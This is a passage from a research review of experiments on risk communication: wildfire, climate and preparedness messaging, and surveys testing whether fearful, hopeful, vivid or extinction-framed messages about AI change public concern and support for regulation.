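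The team advised campaigners to use relevant crises to draw attention to the larger risk. COVID-19 soon provided one, but it does not seem to have had the effect they hoped for. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a later guide to the subject, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation said that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were tired of hearing about the pandemic and paying for it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, also described COVID fatigue in government.

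### Why extinction fails to upset people

Sandman's explanation of public indifference starts from outrage, his term for how much a risk upsets people, whatever its size. He compares a hazard that kills 50 people a year across a country with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year (0.1 × 5,000 / 10), but people will probably accept the scattered deaths and refuse to live with the threat to the neighbourhood. By this reasoning, extinction ought to cause a great deal of outrage because it is catastrophic, exotic and memorable.

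Sandman gives five reasons why people often don't act on warnings of catastrophe. Some find the prospect unbearable and deny it, and repeating how serious it is makes the denial worse. Many believe that nothing would help, or that nothing they personally could do would help. Few feel responsible for preventing a nuclear war as they do for driving safely. People also tend to treat "extremely unlikely" as impossible, and to associate anyone who disagrees with street-corner prophets of doom. Finally, they may dislike the remedy more than the danger. When Sandman campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s, he met Americans who feared Soviet domination more than extinction. He thinks that AI's benefits likewise make people reluctant to consider an AI takeover.

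Sandman thinks the remedy is to make people more upset, since teaching them statistics does "shockingly little good". He points out that people began wearing seat belts less because they feared death than because they might get a ticket or their children made a fuss. Campaigners against drunk driving made it shameful. His examples suggest that messages about extinction should discuss who is behaving badly and who has no say in the matter, though he does not provide a script for them. By contrast, one Johns Hopkins interviewee recommended sticking to numbers because "you sound practical, you sound reasonable, you sound calm".

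The advice also conflicts on familiarity. Schoch-Spana and colleagues want to attach catastrophic risks to a word that everyone knows, whereas Sandman lists familiarity as something that reduces outrage. Both could be right about different audiences. A finance minister dividing a budget may need a familiar problem with a price, while a voter who has never thought about the subject may need a reason to care.

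Sandman also describes a "seesaw". People who are torn between how awful a danger is and how unlikely it is tend to focus on whichever one the speaker plays down. To alarm them, he would say, "Even though it's really awful, look how unlikely it is", and let them object that it is still awful. He applies this only to ambivalent people, and thinks those with no opinion will probably take the message at face value. Sandman supports the idea, like most of his argument, with his experience as a consultant, though it would be easy to test in a survey experiment.

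### What makes households prepare

In *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012) examined how Americans responded to the preparedness advice they received from the Department of Homeland Security, journalists, employers and friends after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The study used telephone interviews with 3,300 households in 2007 and early 2008, which covered four precautions: making an emergency plan, stockpiling supplies, buying protective items such as gas masks or duct tape, and copying important documents. On average, people had received information about two of the four and had taken 1.2 of them, for any reason, including natural disasters.

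Knowing other people who had prepared was the best predictor of preparing. Households one standard deviation higher on this measure had taken about a third of a standard deviation more precautions, with the other factors in the model held constant (standardised coefficient 0.33). The coefficient was 0.18 for believing that the precautions work, 0.17 for having received information about them and 0.14 for feeling well informed about what to do. Wood and colleagues concluded that campaigns should communicate actions rather than risk.

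The survey supports only part of that conclusion. People who have stockpiled food may have like-minded friends or remember more of the advice they received, so the coefficients do not prove that having such friends or receiving advice caused them to prepare. The model also leaves out how likely or serious people thought an attack was, so it cannot show that advice works better than warnings. A 2025 review, *Psychological influences and implications for household disaster preparedness*, calls risk perception crucial but describes its effects on particular precautions as "diverse and complex".

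How prepared a population appears also depends on what researchers count. *Association of US Households' Disaster Preparedness With Socioeconomic Characteristics, Composition, and Region* (Zamboni and Martin, 2020) found that 68.9% of 16,725 American households met at least half of the recommendations on its list, which sounds much better than 1.2 out of 4. Households were more likely to have the recommended resources than to have taken the recommended actions.

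Experiments on what officials can do about this have had mixed results. *Developing Behavioral and Evidence-Based Programs for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (2020) describes letters that invited more than 4,500 homeowners to look up their own wildfire risk online. Some letters were basic, some were personalised and some included a social comparison. About 12% of the homeowners visited the site, and the type of letter made no significant difference. Reading a social comparison in a letter may influence homeowners less than seeing a neighbour clear brush.

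Face-to-face workshops in the United States and Turkey did better, and participants were still better prepared for earthquakes and fires a year later. Preparedness improved most among homeowners and participants who had expected precautions to help. But the control groups, who attended no workshop, also changed their behaviour, possibly because researchers had inspected their homes.

### A burning house on a postcard

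Practitioners who write to homeowners about wildfires often assume that a frightening picture will get more attention. Byerly Flint, Champ and colleagues (2022), in *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases*, asked 120 practitioners to choose between a photograph of a burning house and an aerial view of a town. Most (83%) thought the burning house would do more to get homeowners to learn about their risk. Some of that majority still would not have used it, and one worried that people would see it as "a scare tactic".

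The researchers and the fire department of Ashland, Oregon, then sent 5,785 homeowners a postcard showing either a burning house or a view of the town, chosen at random. Each card gave the address of a web page about the risk to the owner's property. Of the homeowners sent the burning house, 18.8% visited the page, compared with 19.7% of those sent the view of the town, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate online experiment with 440 homeowners, the picture of the burning house had made people more fearful and worried but no more willing to visit such a page.

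The frightening picture worked better for safer properties than for more dangerous ones, a difference the average does not show. The fire department had scored every property from 0 to 1,000 for wildfire risk. At a score of zero, the picture raised visits by an estimated 9.1 percentage points, but this advantage shrank by 2.2 percentage points for every 100 points of risk. By these figures, the picture had no effect at a score of about 410 and reduced visits above that, discouraging the people who most needed the information.

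Byerly Flint and colleagues suggest that owners of high-risk properties felt less able to protect themselves, since they can't move a steep hillside or cut down a neighbour's trees. Witte's model would predict this. But the researchers did not measure how much control the owners felt they had, and the two pictures differed in more than tone. The calm one showed the recipients' own town, while the burning house was from a magazine story about California. In the online experiment, people found the burning house less relevant to themselves.

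A local reference can make a large difference without any change in tone. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) reports an experiment with 12,985 Australian homeowners in areas prone to wildfire. According to Nautilus' *How to Really Convince People to Prepare for Climate Disasters*, all received emails with tips such as cleaning gutters and cutting back trees, but only half of the emails mentioned the recipient's suburb. Those who saw their suburb's name were about twice as likely to click for more information. Clicking on a link doesn't show that someone went on to clean the gutters, and the same caution applies to the postcards.

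### Gloomy messages and letters from the future

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of warming. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about reducing emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

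The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other method. It also reduced the number of trees people earned. Among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, it lowered support for climate policy. This last result is less certain than the first because the researchers had to estimate those initial beliefs statistically.

Despair may explain the drop in tree planting, but so may fatigue, because the methods that reduced planting also took the longest and the task came at the end of the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, but five other methods then seemed to increase tree planting. Since the control group read nothing about the climate, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the message's gloomy tone from that of its information. It does show that a campaigner who judged messages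 only by shares would have chosen one that did worse on every measure requiring more than a click.

Methods closer to a preparedness message had small positive effects on policy support. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future, describing one's current actions on climate change, raised support by 2.6 points out of 100, the largest average effect. A message about effective collective action also raised support, mainly among people who already believed at least modestly in climate change.

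In a linked study, behavioural scientists tried to predict the results for the United States. They predicted effects on beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. This is a reason for caution about the Johns Hopkins recommendations too, since experts seem least reliable at predicting what people will do.

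*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the manner of a message from its content. In this preregistered experiment, American parents read about two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Some read a neutral report. Others read the same scenarios in a personal letter, which an AI system had written in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child as an adult.

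The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy. On a seven-point scale, the estimated effect was −0.01 for the stranger's letter (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18) and −0.05 for the child's (−0.25 to 0.14), so any real increase is probably less than a fifth of a point. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did so was an estimated three to four percentage points higher with the letters, but this difference could be due to chance.

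An analysis the researchers hadn't planned suggests why the letters failed. Compared with the report, the stranger's letter made the good future seem 0.42 points less likely on a seven-point scale, and the child's letter made it seem 0.30 points less likely. Parents who thought the good future likely also tended to support climate policy more. The letters' vivid descriptions of success may have reminded readers how far away it is.

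The experiment was preregistered, but uneven dropout may still have biased its results. Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. That left 659 in the report group, 515 with the stranger's letter and 480 with the child's. If the groups started out equal in size, about 82% of the report group remained, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter groups. Parents who continued with the letters may have cared more about the climate to begin with, which would make the letters look more persuasive than they were.

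### False security and resignation

Some critics of preparedness advice fear that people who have stored water and batteries will feel safe and stop demanding prevention. Others fear that obviously inadequate advice will make people give up. The first complaint was familiar during the Cold War. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told households how to build a refuge inside their homes and survive the fallout from a nuclear attack. The historian E. P. Thompson replied in his pamphlet *Protest and Survive* that such preparations made nuclear war easier to contemplate.

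There is little evidence for false security. In the survey by Wood and colleagues, people who had received more advice had taken more precautions, but the researchers didn't ask whether they had become less interested in preventing attacks. The climate experiment is more relevant. In all 12 of its groups, people who supported climate policy more strongly also earned more trees, so there was no sign that people who did one felt excused from the other. But this is only a correlation, and people who care about the climate would probably do more of both. To settle this, researchers would have to give preparedness advice to a random half of their participants and then ask everyone how much they want governments to prevent the danger.

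The evidence for resignation is somewhat stronger, at least when the danger seems larger than the remedy. Homeowners in Ashland with the most dangerous properties turned away from the frightening postcard even though it told them where to find help. The letters from 2050 made success seem less likely. The frightening or vivid material probably caused both effects, though, and neither experiment tested practical advice by itself. The workshops in the United States and Turkey are evidence that practical help can lead people to do more.

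### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments tested a preparedness message about AI. The closest experiment on AI used a hopeful article. More evidence may come from a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding from 2025 to 2028. ORI's *The End of the World* describes the project's plans for national surveys and message experiments on human extinction and catastrophic risks, including AI.

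Several of the obstacles Sandman describes apply almost unchanged to AI. People cannot calculate the odds of losing control of it, may doubt that anything they do will matter, and enjoy its benefits in the meantime. The politics may resemble those of climate change, where the Johns Hopkins interviewees had to contend with scientists who disagreed in public and companies that stood to lose money. A warning about AI will therefore probably work better if it includes a believable remedy.

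The wildfire results are harder to apply to AI. A homeowner can clean the gutters, see that the neighbours have done it and look up the risk to a particular address, but nobody can do anything similar about a company losing control of an AI system. Household advice makes sense for some of AI's dangers, such as a blackout caused by attackers using AI, but loss of control is mostly for companies and governments to address. People warning about pandemics can also point to the 1918 influenza, whereas there is no past AI catastrophe to point to.

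On the other hand, AI has identifiable makers. Sandman observes that some extinction risks are nobody's fault and others everybody's, which makes it hard to feel responsible for them or angry about them. With AI, a writer can say which companies should do what, and readers can be angry if those companies don't. For example: "Nobody knows how likely it is that a company will lose control of an AI system, but it is likely enough that companies should rehearse shutting one down while inspectors watch. Ask your representative whether any company has done this." The rehearsals would also be useful after an ordinary software failure, the kind of everyday benefit that the Johns Hopkins interviewees recommended pointing out.

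## Experiments with fearful, hopeful and vivid messages about AI

Johanna Roniger ran the closest thing to a test of preparedness messages about AI for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She compared a fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article about AI catastrophe, after finding almost no earlier research on whether such articles persuade people. She measured perceived risk and the perceived efficacy of regulation as well as support for policies, so her results can show whether a hopeful message makes regulation seem more effective but also makes the risk seem smaller.

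### Three articles about the same catastrophe

Roniger assigned 1,200 Americans at random to four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the control group read none. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that very powerful future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misuse them or people lose control of them. The fearful article dealt only with these dangers. The hopeful one gave more space to promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

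After reading the article, participants reported which emotions it had made them feel. They then rated the existential risk from AI and the risk of other large-scale disasters from AI, each from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and estimated how likely each was within five and ten years. They also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulates AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and whether they would support a six-month pause in some AI development. Finally, they reported how likely they were to look for more information about the risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months.

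| Outcome | Effect of the articles | What the mediation analysis suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one | Fear raised it, but the fearful article was less credible, which held it back |
| Support for a federal regulator | Higher than in the control group after every article, with no significant differences between the articles | Fear, credibility and the belief that regulation works all raised it |
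| Support for a six-month pause | The fearful article had the strongest effect | Fear raised it and hope lowered it |
| Intention to read and talk about the risk | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fearful and hopeful articles | Both fear and hope raised it |

The fearful article, which was only about catastrophe, changed answers at both ends of the risk scale. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low, and 9% of them called it extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Still, more than 90% of the article's readers did not call the risk extremely high.

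Roniger's data support the claim that reading any of the three articles made people more willing to have AI regulated. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could easily have been due to chance. An automatically generated summary posted below her own write-up of the study overstates the result by concluding that hope creates greater support for regulation.

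Fear seems to matter more for the pause. This makes sense because people who expect others to solve a problem have less reason to want work on the technology stopped, but they can still want a regulator. Campaigners for a regulator might therefore choose a different article from campaigners for a pause, although the study is too small to confirm this. Older people and women were also more likely to support a pause.

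Political beliefs may affect support for regulation too. Roniger noted that Republicans saw more risk in AI but were less willing to regulate it. In *Study Report*, Travis M. found no link between political leaning and overall concern about AI among 403 Americans surveyed in October 2025. If Republicans object to federal agencies rather than doubt the danger, a more frightening article will do little to change their minds about a regulator.

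### How fear and hope could end up level

Two articles can produce the same support for a regulator in different ways. In an invented example, readers of a fearful article are 0.8 points more afraid than readers of a hopeful one, and each point of fear adds 0.25 points of support, so their greater fear raises their support by 0.20 points. But they also rate regulation 0.5 points less likely to work, and each point on that rating adds 0.5 points of support, so their lower rating reduces their support by 0.25 points. Overall, support is 0.05 points higher among readers of the hopeful article, a difference far too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

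Roniger's mediation analysis shows a pattern like this, in which the hopeful article also benefited from its credibility. The pattern fits both Witte's model and Slovic's findings, and it explains why fear could be associated with more support for regulation even though the fearful article did not produce the most support.

The mixed article was meant to frighten readers and then tell them what would help, but it did not increase support for regulation significantly more than the other articles did. It may have been too short to do both well, or its advantage may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

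### What 300 people per group can detect

The statistical power of a study is the chance that it will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 300 people in each group, and differences measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

√(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.082.

A difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 0.16 here. For 80% of such studies to pass that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

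(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.082 ≈ 0.23.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance of a significant result with 300 per group | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | about 6,300 |
| 0.10 | 23% | about 1,600 |
| 0.15 | 45% | about 700 |
| 0.20 | 69% | about 390 |
| 0.30 | 96% | about 170 |

Fear appeals on other subjects have had an average effect of about 0.3, mostly compared with a neutral message or no message. An experiment of Roniger's size should usually detect an effect that large. The difference between two warnings about the same danger is likely to be smaller, and if it were 0.10, her study would miss it about three times out of four. So even if tone matters somewhat, one would expect every article to outperform the control and none to clearly outperform another, as she found.

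Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. If the true difference is 0.10, only estimates of 0.16 or more count as significant, so any significant estimate is at least 60% too large. This is a reason to trust the articles' ranking on perceived risk more than the exact differences between them.

Roniger suggested that a later study should question people before and after they read. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the smallest difference that can be reliably detected with 300 people per group from 0.23 to about 0.16.

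She also acknowledged weaknesses in her study, which was her first of this kind and which she had only a summer to complete. She wrote that she had "tested too many things without robust hypotheses" and had struggled to choose between statistical analyses. The questions described above yield ten outcomes, and the four groups can be compared in six pairs, which makes 60 possible tests. If the articles had no effect, about three of these tests would be significant by chance. The small effects on people's intentions to read and talk are the most likely to be flukes.

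### Whether measuring emotions is enough

A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, raised the more basic problem that each tone was represented by one article, so some other feature of the articles could have caused the differences. For example, the hopeful article may have been better written or contained one especially convincing fact.

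Roniger agreed that the articles "most certainly" differed in other ways, although she had written all three herself to keep them comparable. She had therefore asked participants what they felt and used their answers in her analysis. If people who felt more fear also saw more risk, she could argue that the emotion mattered, and not just an unintended difference between the articles.

Her reply is only partly convincing. Her measurements can confirm that the fearful article frightened people, but mediation analysis is as unreliable here as elsewhere and cannot show that fear changed their opinions. Becoming convinced that AI could kill everyone would probably frighten a reader, so fear and perceived risk would rise together even if the belief came first.

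The climate experiment with letters from 2050 shows that such correlations can be misleading. Powdthavee and colleagues asked parents how relaxed, hopeful, motivated, guilty and afraid they felt about the future. A model based on these five emotions explained 47% of the variation in support for climate policy, compared with 25% for a model based on psychological distance, vividness and empathy. But the letters had no significant effect on motivation, fear, hope or guilt. The only detectable change was that parents who read the letter from their own child felt slightly less relaxed. Emotions can therefore predict people's views on a policy well even when a message changes neither the emotions nor the views.

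To show that an emotion changes opinions, researchers have to assign the emotion at random. *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this by showing Americans videos that induced positive or negative emotions. Negative emotions increased support for trade protection and restrictive immigration policies. This makes it more plausible that fear could increase support for restricting AI. However, the videos' content may have affected opinions separately from the emotions they induced, and opinions about AI may respond differently from opinions about immigration.

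Even if fear caused the effect, the article's tone may not have caused the fear. The fearful article described dangers and left out the efforts to reduce them, and that selection of facts could frighten a reader even in dry prose.

A single pair of articles is too few to test the effect of tone, even if both contain the same facts. Suppose tone has no effect, but articles on the same subject vary in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 0.1 because some are clearer or better argued. Two articles will then typically differ by √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14, and adding more readers will only measure that accidental difference more precisely. With ten articles in each tone, the typical difference between the two averages falls to about 0.04. A convincing experiment would use many articles, each in an alarmed and a calm version, preferably by several writers.

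### Vivid stories about one person

A message is vivid if readers can easily picture what it describes, whether or not it frightens them. "Humanity could go extinct" is frightening but hard to picture, while the letters from a successful 2050 were vivid and cheerful. The invented messages below vary vividness and fear separately.

| Tone | One person | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Ruth, 74, picked up the phone in her kitchen and heard her grandson ask for $2,000. The voice was a copy made with AI, and she paid. | Last year criminals used AI to copy the voices of relatives and took an average of $2,000 each from 3,000 people over 70. |
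| Alarmed | Ruth, 74, picked up the phone in her kitchen and heard her grandson beg for $2,000. The voice was a sinister AI fake. She paid, and your grandmother could be next. | A terrifying wave of AI fakes hit 3,000 people over 70 last year. Criminals copied the voices of relatives and took an average of $2,000 from each victim. No family is safe. |

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, by Ward and colleagues, compared two versions of short stories about AI risks, one about a single victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. The study, Tabi Ward's honours thesis, had 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read one story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT in June 2023 and edited them to keep their length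 and tone similar.

Participants rated their concern about AI's risks before and after reading. Concern rose after every story, and it rose more after the stories about one victim. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but was only 0.06 points on the concern scale. Reading about a danger at all may therefore matter more than whether the story has a named victim, although this experiment had no control group that read about something else.

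The small size of the effect is less surprising given a failed replication in 2023, in which one identified victim attracted no more donations than statistics did. Ward and colleagues measured concern rather than donations, so the two results do not contradict each other. Their use of four pairs of stories is a strength, since four pairs are less likely than one to differ by accident.

Readers also rated the stories about one victim as more vivid. In the mediation analysis, vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and a feeling that the risk was controllable accounted for almost none. The researchers' conclusion that vividness fully explained the effect is too strong, because the remaining 0.02 points have a margin of error of about 0.06 in either direction, so something else could account for as much as the whole effect. The analysis also relies on readers' own ratings of vividness,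 the same weakness as in Roniger's analysis of fear.

Fear could be that other explanation. The analysis included measures of vividness and perceived control but not fear, and a story about one person's suffering may be more upsetting as well as easier to picture. The study does show that a writer can raise concern a little by choosing a different subject for the story, without using more alarming language.

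### Whether vividness works for extinction

Three of the four subjects were harms that AI had already caused. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, reports that people generally take such harms more seriously than a future in which AI threatens humanity. Existing harms are also much easier to illustrate with a real victim. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for existential risks, which could affect billions of people but have not yet happened. However, their most compelling story was the hypothetical one, about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. A story can apparently be compelling without having happened, but one poisoning is still much easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

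One reader of the study doubted that it applied to existential risk, and thought that overly specific accounts of such risks seem to backfire. Details give sceptics more to reject. Each added event also makes a scenario less probable, even though it may make the scenario feel more believable. The letters from 2050 had a similar problem, because their vivid descriptions of success made readers think success was less likely.

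A pilot study, however, offers tentative evidence that a story may raise concern about AI more than other kinds of text. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four texts. One listed experts' concerns, one explained how AI can pursue its goals too literally, and one compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company. The fourth told a story in which AI systems gradually take over, starting with a badly judged email to a lawyer and ending with AI running companies and countries. On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), readers of the story averaged 1.88, while the other groups averaged between 1.24 and 1.52. Readers of the story also reported the largest increase in support for federal regulation.

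None of these differences was statistically significant. With 25 people per text, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations, far more than one could expect from a few minutes of reading. People also spent over four minutes on the survey with the story and less than two on the survey with the text about experts, so length may have mattered as much as vividness.

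Wilson concluded that public concern is easy to influence, because 79% of participants said that the text had made them more concerned. But the study had no control group and asked people to judge how much their own concern had changed, with three answers for "more" and only one for "less". A fifth of the participants were friends and relatives. This method tends to overstate persuasion, so the 79% is not comparable with results from randomised controlled experiments.

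Making a distant danger feel close may also change opinions less than hoped. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which people worked with an AI system to write personal simulations of a long-term risk, one related to science funding and the other to satellites. The simulations made the risks feel closer than a short expert text did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but their effect on attitudes was less consistent. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and people's views on it were more closely tied to ideology. Vivid messages about AI may likewise change fewer minds as the subject becomes more familiar and political.

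Politicians may respond to stories too. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) makes that case and argues that stories are as important as expert information.

### A larger experiment on optimism and pessimism

None of these newer studies repeats Roniger's experiment. The closest large study is about jobs rather than catastrophe. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most read one of three fictitious political statements about AI and automation, while a control group of 3,304 read none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined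 the two.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. If the three groups that read a statement were equal in size, each had about 2,700 people, enough to detect differences of about 0.08 standard deviations between statements. That is a third of the smallest difference Roniger could reliably detect.

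The statements differed less in their effects on support for particular policies. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. There was weaker evidence that they also raised support for education and for constraints on big technology companies. Reading about the subject at all may have made these measures seem more relevant. But support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

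Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign a petition on Change.org, then gave them a link to it. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about three percentage points. The researchers conclude that political messages about AI changed what people wanted but, overall, made them less likely to mobilise for it. People may feel less need to act when a politician has just promised to deal with the problem.

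Nearly 43% of all participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Among those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Since so few people acted on their intention to sign, Roniger's participants may also not have followed through on their reported plans to read and talk about AI risk.

This experiment can't isolate the effect of tone either, because the statements made opposite predictions and promised different laws. It does suggest people were open to arguments they didn't already agree with. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic one had more effect on those who started out negative, so opinions moved closer together.

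## Experiments that set AI's dangers against its benefits

Many critics of extinction warnings agree that the public should worry about AI, but they argue that people who worry about extinction will care less about wrongful arrests, deepfakes and lost jobs. Two political scientists tested whether this happens with 10,800 people. They and two other teams also showed people good news about AI, which is a rough substitute for reassuring them.

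### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

The journal Nature made the claim in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price and Connelly (2023) quote this line in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*.

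Alex Hanna, who studies the labour behind AI, and the linguist Emily Bender were more concerned about regulators. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They wrote that software was already discriminating in housing and health care and helping employers underpay workers.

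A more recent version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) noted that the foundation Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme had placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. They also objected to the reasoning that, if a trillion people could live in the future, a 1% chance of extinction means an average loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic will put extinction ahead of every present harm, even if someone explains it calmly.

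The claim returned after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball added that the industry had been allowed to "set the terms of debate". Marcus thinks a decade of doom talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time they hear that AI could kill everyone.

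In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the argument against extinction talk into premises and found most of them poorly supported. One premise is that extinction talk increases investment, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom. Another is that it gives executives too much influence, but tobacco and energy executives had plenty of influence while playing risks down. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the team has a stake in the debate.

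They also mention that Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, wanted people to focus on AI's current problems. This doesn't fit well with the theory that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Such talk may help companies that market themselves as careful, but it may annoy the others.

A survey experiment can test the critics' claims about what worries ordinary people, but their claims about investors, donors and legislators need other evidence.

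### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, run between February and June 2024 with different participants in each. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

In each study, three randomly assigned groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in framing but be similar in style.

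Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure they call capability. They came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

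The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. A p-value shown as 0.00 is less than 0.005. The adjusted p-values correct for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Raw p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
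| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
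| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Of the seven changes in the ratings of immediate risks, six were increases and one was a decrease. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen.

 

In Study 2, readers of the extinction headlines thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened (−0.42). The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but this is weak evidence that the headlines don't distract people from immediate harms. The adjustment reduces false positives by making effects harder to detect, which makes it easier for Hoes and Gilardi to conclude that there is no distraction. Their stronger evidence comes from Study 3, where they asked the question again and the fall did not recur.

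Even so, the two results differ by 0.53 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1 time in 100. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.15 for each result, and so about 0.21 for the difference. Differences between the studies might explain the gap. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them. The two results average to a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, which is compatible with a little distraction or none.

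The impact question may also be a poor measure. Participants in Study 3 reasonably thought existential risks were much less likely than immediate ones, but they gave both about the same score for impact. If they had taken the question literally, they would presumably have scored the end of humanity higher than biased software.

### What the null result rules out

The size of effect that Study 3 could have missed follows from its p-values. For the impact of immediate harms, a change of 0.11 with a p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.145, so the 95% confidence interval is

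0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145, or about −0.17 to 0.39.

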